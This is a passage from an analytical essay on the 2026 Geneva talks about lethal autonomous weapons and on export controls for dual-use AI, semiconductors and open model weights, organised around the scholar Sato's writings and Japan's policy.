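Sato does not draw either conclusion himself. His 2015 and 2019 outlines and the summary of his 2018 talk contain no endorsement or criticism of the government's position. The 2019 outline has a heading on AI in Japan's defence guidelines and medium-term procurement programme of the time, but gives no assessment. Sato also takes no position on a treaty in these sources. He recorded that others opposed a ban, which is not evidence that he opposed one himself.

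### How the talks ended in 2026

The GGE finished its three-year mandate on 4 September 2026 by adopting a report with agreed "elements" of a future instrument. The report's description of LAWS is close to the usual one, but it excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and timing.

Much of the report resembles what Japan asked for in 2024, including a responsible chain of command, limits on targets and operations, and safeguards against biased data. It also asks states to guard against automation bias. The Red Cross objected that the group had failed to agree on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of humanitarian law. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had wide support, but the final text omitted it.

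On 29 October, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament approved a draft resolution urging CCW members to move on to negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Japan did not vote against the resolution, but 日本時事新聞 does not report how it voted.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, where the parties assess the whole convention, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Midway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The main proposals differed in ambition and pace. Seven countries were behind the fastest one: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

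| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft for the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument whose legal status remains open | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting | 10 days a year |

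Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal to negotiate a protocol grew weaker over successive drafts. By Thursday evening, it was full of square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which few delegates seemed to understand. Supporters of a treaty then retreated to a protocol, then to an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", and finally to one with "binding and non-binding elements". Løvold plainly favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the account of the drafts is detailed and fits the published outcome.

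At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still required the GGE to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The GGE now has until 2028 to write the instrument by consensus. It will also recommend the text's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The previous mandate covered only the elements of a text. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stresses that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Red Cross called this a missed opportunity, and Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere, a possibility Minami had raised eight years before.

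Japan attended, but 日本時事新聞 found no statement by its delegation in the published documents, so it is unclear whether Japan supported the protocol, resisted it or stayed out of the argument. The result suits the preferences Japan stated in 2024 quite well, since the talks continue in the CCW, by consensus and with the major military powers present. But this approach has not produced the effective rules that were supposed to justify it. The newspaper finds Japan's reasoning sound but wants the government to say, before the GGE meets again on 1 March 2027, whether it still holds that position and what rules it wants.

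Sato made no forecast that can be compared with these events. He only named the topics he thought worth raising. The technology gap explains part of the October vote, because the United States, Russia and Israel all have advanced military technology to protect. It explains Belarus's vote less well, and the 163 supporters must have included several countries with advanced arms industries.

His pairing of "disarmament" and "humanitarian" has held up better. The September report restates how humanitarian law limits the use of LAWS, and under the November mandate the GGE is to spell out how that law applies. The proposals that would have removed whole classes of weapon were dropped. The 2018 doubt about fast systems also remains relevant. In its report, the GGE asks states to make sure that people can stop or disable a weapon, but only "to the extent feasible", and this may not be feasible for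 an interceptor that has seconds to fire.

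## Export controls, dual-use AI and competition with China

Governments that doubt the Geneva talks will restrain their rivals can use export controls to try to keep the technology from them. These controls need no consensus, because each government decides what may leave its territory. Sato studied export controls long before he took up autonomous weapons, and he ended his March 2014 lecture on unmanned weapons by asking what role such controls should have.

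### Matching the rules to the weapon

The 2014 outline contains a short scheme for choosing between kinds of arms control, starting with how widely a weapon has spread. Sato recommends international treaties or codes of conduct for widely dispersed weapons, and a "control regime" (管理レジーム) for those concentrated in a few hands. This is presumably an arrangement in which the few possible suppliers agree on whom to refuse.

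He then distinguishes weapons by how destructive they are. For highly destructive weapons, such as nuclear ones, the aim is to prevent horizontal proliferation, the spread of a weapon to new holders, by preserving the gap between those who have them and those who don't. For less destructive weapons, the aim is transparency, which Sato links to preventing vertical proliferation, the growth in number or quality among existing holders. The idea is presumably that states that can see each other's arsenals have less reason to build more out of fear.

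Sato did not combine the two scales in a table, but together they give four cases.

| Spread | Highly destructive | Less destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Few holders | Control regime to preserve the gap (nuclear weapons) | Control regime to ensure transparency |
| Many holders | Treaty or code of conduct, though little gap is left to preserve | Treaty or code of conduct to ensure transparency (unmanned weapons in 2014) |

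Sato classed unmanned weapons as widespread and, "at present", less destructive. He concluded that states should aim for international rules on developing and deploying them. This is one of the few clear recommendations in his outlines, and it goes beyond transparency, since a state can be open about a weapon it should not have developed. But he did not say whether the rules should be binding, and his recommendation covers unmanned weapons, not autonomous ones. He noted only that autonomous weapons had not yet appeared, so any debate was about their potential.

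Six months later he discussed LAWS directly. Kawaguchi (2016), in *今後の軍事科学技術の進展と軍備管理等に係る一考察*, a study in the journal of Sato's old institute, summarises a September 2014 article in which Sato sketched three ways of applying existing arms control to them:

- Governments could break the weapon down into its component technologies, assess the military risk of each, and put the risky ones under existing export controls.
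- They could ban the development of technologies that threaten the safety of human society, and later form regional zones that keep LAWS out, much like nuclear-weapon-free zones.
- They could rely on the restraint of developers, freezing development and placing the technology under international management until the legal and moral disputes are resolved.

These differ greatly in how much they demand, and Kawaguchi's summary does not show which Sato preferred. Export control is the easiest to start because the licensing offices already exist. But Kawaguchi points out that while officials can identify the dangerous materials in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by their power to kill, nobody can judge how lethal an autonomous weapon is from its components alone.

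### Nuclear weapons, cheap drones and downloadable models

Sato's scheme fits nuclear weapons well in that few states have them and the materials are hard to make and possible to count. But the scheme reserves treaties for widely spread weapons, and nuclear weapons are covered by the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty is meant to keep them from spreading beyond five recognised holders, and international inspectors check that other members do not divert civilian nuclear material. States often use both treaties and control regimes, so the choice between them is less clear-cut than the outline implies.

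The next two tests apply Sato's scheme to cheap armed drones and downloadable AI models, which he did not do himself. Cheap drones have spread even further than the unmanned weapons of 2014, and a single one usually does limited damage. Under the scheme, the recommended response would therefore still be common rules and transparency. But transparency is now harder to achieve. A government can declare how many drones it owns, but others could not tell from that number whether the drones' software selects targets. That capability is what matters to the Geneva talks, yet it can differ between two drones that are physically identical, and a software update can add or remove it overnight.

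Downloadable models are harder to control. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine what a trained model does, so anyone can run a copy and no government can recall it. How destructive a model is depends on the user, since the same model may sort holiday photographs or help to find targets. Horizontal and vertical proliferation also merge, because a new holder can improve the model at once. A control regime is useless once a model is public, so control depends on the developer's decision whether to publish it. Of Sato's three routes, relying on developers' restraint fits this case best, although it looked the least practical in 2014.

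The scheme is hardest to apply when a widely spread weapon becomes highly destructive, for instance if thousands of cheap drones could attack a city together without pilots. Under the scheme, a treaty would address the weapon's spread and preserving a gap would address its destructiveness, but that gap has already closed. Sato's "at present" suggests he knew the classification could change, but the outline has no rule for what to do then.

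Chemical weapons offer a partial answer. They can kill on a large scale, yet many of the chemicals in them have ordinary industrial uses. As Kawaguchi explains, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals according to their purpose, sets thresholds for quantity and concentration, and sends inspectors into civilian industry. States stopped trying to preserve a gap and banned the weapons for everyone. But software has no concentration to measure, so inspectors would have much less to check. That difficulty is a reason to agree on rules for drones early, while they are still in the less destructive category.

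### Why AI strains list control

Most export controls rely on government lists of goods and technologies that exporters need a licence to send abroad. Governments usually define these items by measurable features, such as the precision of a machine tool. This works as long as officials can describe the dangerous items and tell them apart from harmless ones.

AI makes both difficult, and Sato devoted much of his March 2019 outline to the problem. He began with the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 American law that extended controls to "emerging and foundational" technologies. Roughly, emerging technologies are still being developed, and foundational ones are those that many other products depend on. Kazuto Suzuki, a scholar of science and technology policy, explains in *現代的経済安全保障の論点* (2021) that the United States wanted to restrict exports to China of technologies with possible future military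 uses, including AI and technology for unmanned weapons. He adds that China was already strong in both.

Sato lists "the stage before list control" under this law. At that stage, officials have to act before anyone knows which version of a technology will matter to armies. Listing "image recognition" would cover every phone maker, but if officials wait until a specific targeting program exists, its developers may already have published the method.

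He also lists the control of "technology not premised on export". He gives no example, but teaching is an obvious one. A professor in Tokyo can teach a foreign student a sensitive technique without sending anything abroad, and the student can then take the knowledge home. Governments deal with this by treating some transfers inside the country as "deemed exports". Company takeovers can also transfer technology. Suzuki cites the Chinese purchase of the German robot maker KUKA in 2016, which included its robotics expertise.

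Algorithms and training data pose a different problem for export controls. An algorithm can be an idea that fits on a page. A set of vehicle photographs made for insurers could be relabelled and used to train a weapon to recognise army trucks. A control list would have to name either the photographs, which most people would use harmlessly, or the labels, which anyone with enough staff can produce.

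Private companies hold much of the most useful data. Sato names GAFA (Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon), Alibaba, Rakuten and Yahoo, and asks who owns the information they collect and how states might use it for security. Nearby he lists "issues in state control of information" and a heading on a "Chinese-style public security model", under which he puts both the reassurance and the problems of a surveillance society. The connection seems to be that a government that controls data closely enough to keep it from rivals also gains power over its own citizens, although Sato does not spell this out.

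He answers none of these questions in the outline. Most appear only as headings, such as the handling of open-source information and the future of the US interagency review process. He writes two as questions, asking why information should be protected at all and what methods exist besides list control. Under the first, he lists privacy, intellectual property and patents, followed by "anything else?"

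Sato had described one possible answer to the second question fourteen years earlier, in a September 2005 outline on American export policy. He contrasted shortening the list and guarding the remaining items more strictly with looking at who wanted to import an item and for what purpose. Japan now combines a list with checks on the user and the purpose. The trade ministry's guide for universities, *安全保障貿易に係る機微技術管理ガイダンス* (2025), describes "catch-all" control, which can require a licence even for unlisted items if the user or the intended use raises concern. The rules depend partly on whether the destination belongs to "Group A", the countries whose export controls Japan considers strict.

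Catch-all controls suit AI better than a list of controlled items does, because they focus on the user. But they need an exporter who can question the buyer, and nobody does this when someone downloads a public model.

### Military-civil fusion and non-state users

Checking the user also assumes that civilian and military users are separate. In his June 2018 talk, Sato mentioned that China was pursuing "military-civil fusion", its policy of making civilian technology and companies serve the armed forces, and vice versa. According to the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, he mentioned this alongside the point that developers make much AI for civilian purposes and expect it to be used in many fields. The summary gives China's policy one sentence and records no judgement on it.

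The consequence for export control is still serious. A Japanese company that sells to a Chinese hospital supplier may check the buyer thoroughly without learning where the technology will end up. In its 2023 briefing *安全保障貿易管理と大学・研究機関における機微技術管理について*, Japan's trade ministry similarly linked military-civil fusion and emerging technologies to more varied leaks, especially through people. By then, Japan had widened its deemed-export rules to cover residents under foreign influence.

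The United States also mixes the civilian and military sectors. In 2005 Sato listed the American forces' growing dependence on civilian products among the factors shaping US export policy, and Project Maven later showed how far that dependence could go. The difference is that American companies can refuse military work more freely than Chinese ones, and Google's staff publicly urged Google to do so.

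Sato's 2018 talk also covered terrorists and other non-state groups, which might use AI because it is a civilian technology. The summary again attributes the point to others. His March 2019 outline may take it further. Under the spread of AI, it lists "how to use AI that is not 'reliable'" and adds the words "necessity and sufficiency". This plausibly means that some users need much less reliability than others. An army may reject a drone that attacks the wrong target one time in ten, while a group that wants to spread fear may find it good enough. If so, the caution of professional armies offers no protection against these users, who can use older or cheaper technology that no export control list covers.

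The GGE's 2019 principles require states that develop or acquire lethal autonomous weapons to consider the risks of proliferation and of terrorists obtaining them, as the lawyer Arimoto (2025) explains in *軍事AIに関する国際的な議論の動向及び取組みのご紹介*. Another principle is that policy should not hamper the peaceful use of autonomous technology. These principles conflict when peaceful products and weapons use the same software.

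### From non-proliferation to economic security

After 2018 Sato wrote less about keeping weapons from spreading and more about trade control as an instrument of power. His September 2019 talk used Japan's decision to remove South Korea from Group A as its example. He asked whether the trade ministry had acted on practical concerns or political calculation, and whether trade control served non-proliferation or was a tool in a political dispute. He noted that economic pressure often has several aims, that these shift over time, and that its targets may find other suppliers. He also wondered whether it was a "privileged" policy, open only to countries with an economic and technological lead.

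By December 2021 Sato was applying these doubts to economic security, the use and protection of economic strength for political ends. In slides titled *経済と安全保障の現在地*, he questioned the assumption that technology leaks from the West to everyone else, because the relationship between suppliers and recipients was changing. He added in brackets that the problem was not technology leaking out of Japan. The remark is striking because Japan's policy concentrates on preventing leaks, but it makes sense if China no longer needs much of what Japan could withhold.

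In the same slides, Sato asks whether the Cold War has returned and non-proliferation has ended. He also raises a third possibility, that trade control is now a form of risk management. During the Cold War, Western countries denied technology to a rival bloc. Afterwards they mainly tried to keep dangerous weapons from terrorists and a few suspect states. The trade ministry gives a similar history in *安全保障貿易管理を巡る最近の動向* (2024) and describes the present as an age of great-power competition, in which governments try to keep advanced technology from particular countries.

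That possibility is more modest than the other two and probably more realistic for AI. A government that manages risk focuses on stopping the transfers that would do the most harm and accepts that some others will go through.

The rivalry also limits Japan's choices. Suzuki points out that China can use its law against foreign sanctions to retaliate if Japan follows American rules and holds back from trade with Chinese companies. During the Cold War, Japan could simply side with the West because trade between the blocs was small.

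Sato has continued to work on the subject since then. NII lists him as a member of a 2021–2025 research project on a new model of export control for economic security. He also supervised the 2023 Japanese edition of David Baldwin's *Economic Statecraft*, a standard work on economic means of foreign policy. It is unclear from these entries whether he has settled the questions of 2019 and 2021.

### Chips, algorithms and Japan's own rules

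The United States has focused on hardware, repeatedly tightening its controls on advanced semiconductors to hold back China's capabilities in AI and chip-making, according to the trade ministry's 2024 review. Chips are much easier to control through lists than algorithms are, because officials can specify a chip's performance and each chip has to be made in a factory. In Sato's terms, chips are concentrated, so export controls have a chance of preserving a gap in capabilities.

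The historian Chris Miller said in April 2026 that no country, including the United States and China, was even close to self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology (RIETI, *AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The two countries can therefore hurt each other, and Miller said the major powers were increasingly trying to use AI supply chains as political weapons.

China has built its own legal tools, including an export control law and a list of "unreliable entities". Machida (2025) describes both in *中国は経済制裁をどう使おうとしているのか* and notes that people in China regard Western sanctions as the real economic coercion. In August 2020 China added several AI technologies to its catalogue of restricted exports, including speech recognition and the use of personal data to recommend content. At the time, the American government was pressing ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app's American business.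 With the new restrictions, ByteDance would probably need Beijing's approval to include the recommendation algorithm in a sale.

The catalogue supports Sato's doubt about the direction of leaks, since a country only restricts exports of technology that others want. It also shows that list control can extend to AI, since China found a way to name AI technologies. A licence can work for a recommendation algorithm because the company keeps the code secret. But foreign users can benefit from an algorithm through an app without receiving a copy, as TikTok's users do. Restricting the export of an AI model would therefore do little to stop someone abroad from using it online to plan an attack.

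Japan relies on its general export law, which includes list controls, catch-all controls and deemed-export rules, and on a 2022 economic security law. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered a review of the 2022 law in November 2025, according to World Geostrategic Insights. In 2024 Japan also adopted security clearances for people who handle sensitive economic information. These measures mostly protect what Japan already has, and in 2021 Sato described Japan's approach as "defensive".

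### Slower research and leaky borders

The main objection to export controls is that they burden civilian researchers and fail to stop determined buyers. Suzuki makes the second point in *深まる世界秩序の不確実性* (2019), published in the same issue of *Gaiko* as Sato's article on "killer robots". He argues that private companies lead innovation because civilian demand is practically unlimited, while military demand is limited by budgets. Governments cannot fully control the flow of money and people between these companies, so he considers AI hard to contain.

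Export controls also burden research. Tezuka and Igarashi, who surveyed Japanese universities in *大学の安全保障輸出管理体制をめぐるアンケート調査* (2023), write that administrators may have to know which projects could become dual-use, ask laboratories where their money comes from, and make sure that foreign staff and students follow the rules when they return home. A small university may have nobody who works on this full-time. Companies also want simpler rules, and CISTEC (2025), a Japanese trade-control centre, reports that a government subcommittee accepted this as a matter for longer-term study.

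Suzuki replies that governments should assume technology will leak and plan for it. They should work out which technologies are critical, and where to invest to stay ahead even after a rival obtains one. A control that leaks can still delay a rival. This is a good argument for narrow controls on items with few suppliers but a poor one for broad controls, because the delay achieves little if the same rules slow down the researchers who are supposed to stay ahead.

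It also applies much better to some dangers than to others. Restricting advanced chips may slow the training of China's largest models, but drone software that only has to recognise a fuel canister can run on much simpler hardware, which drone builders can buy almost anywhere.
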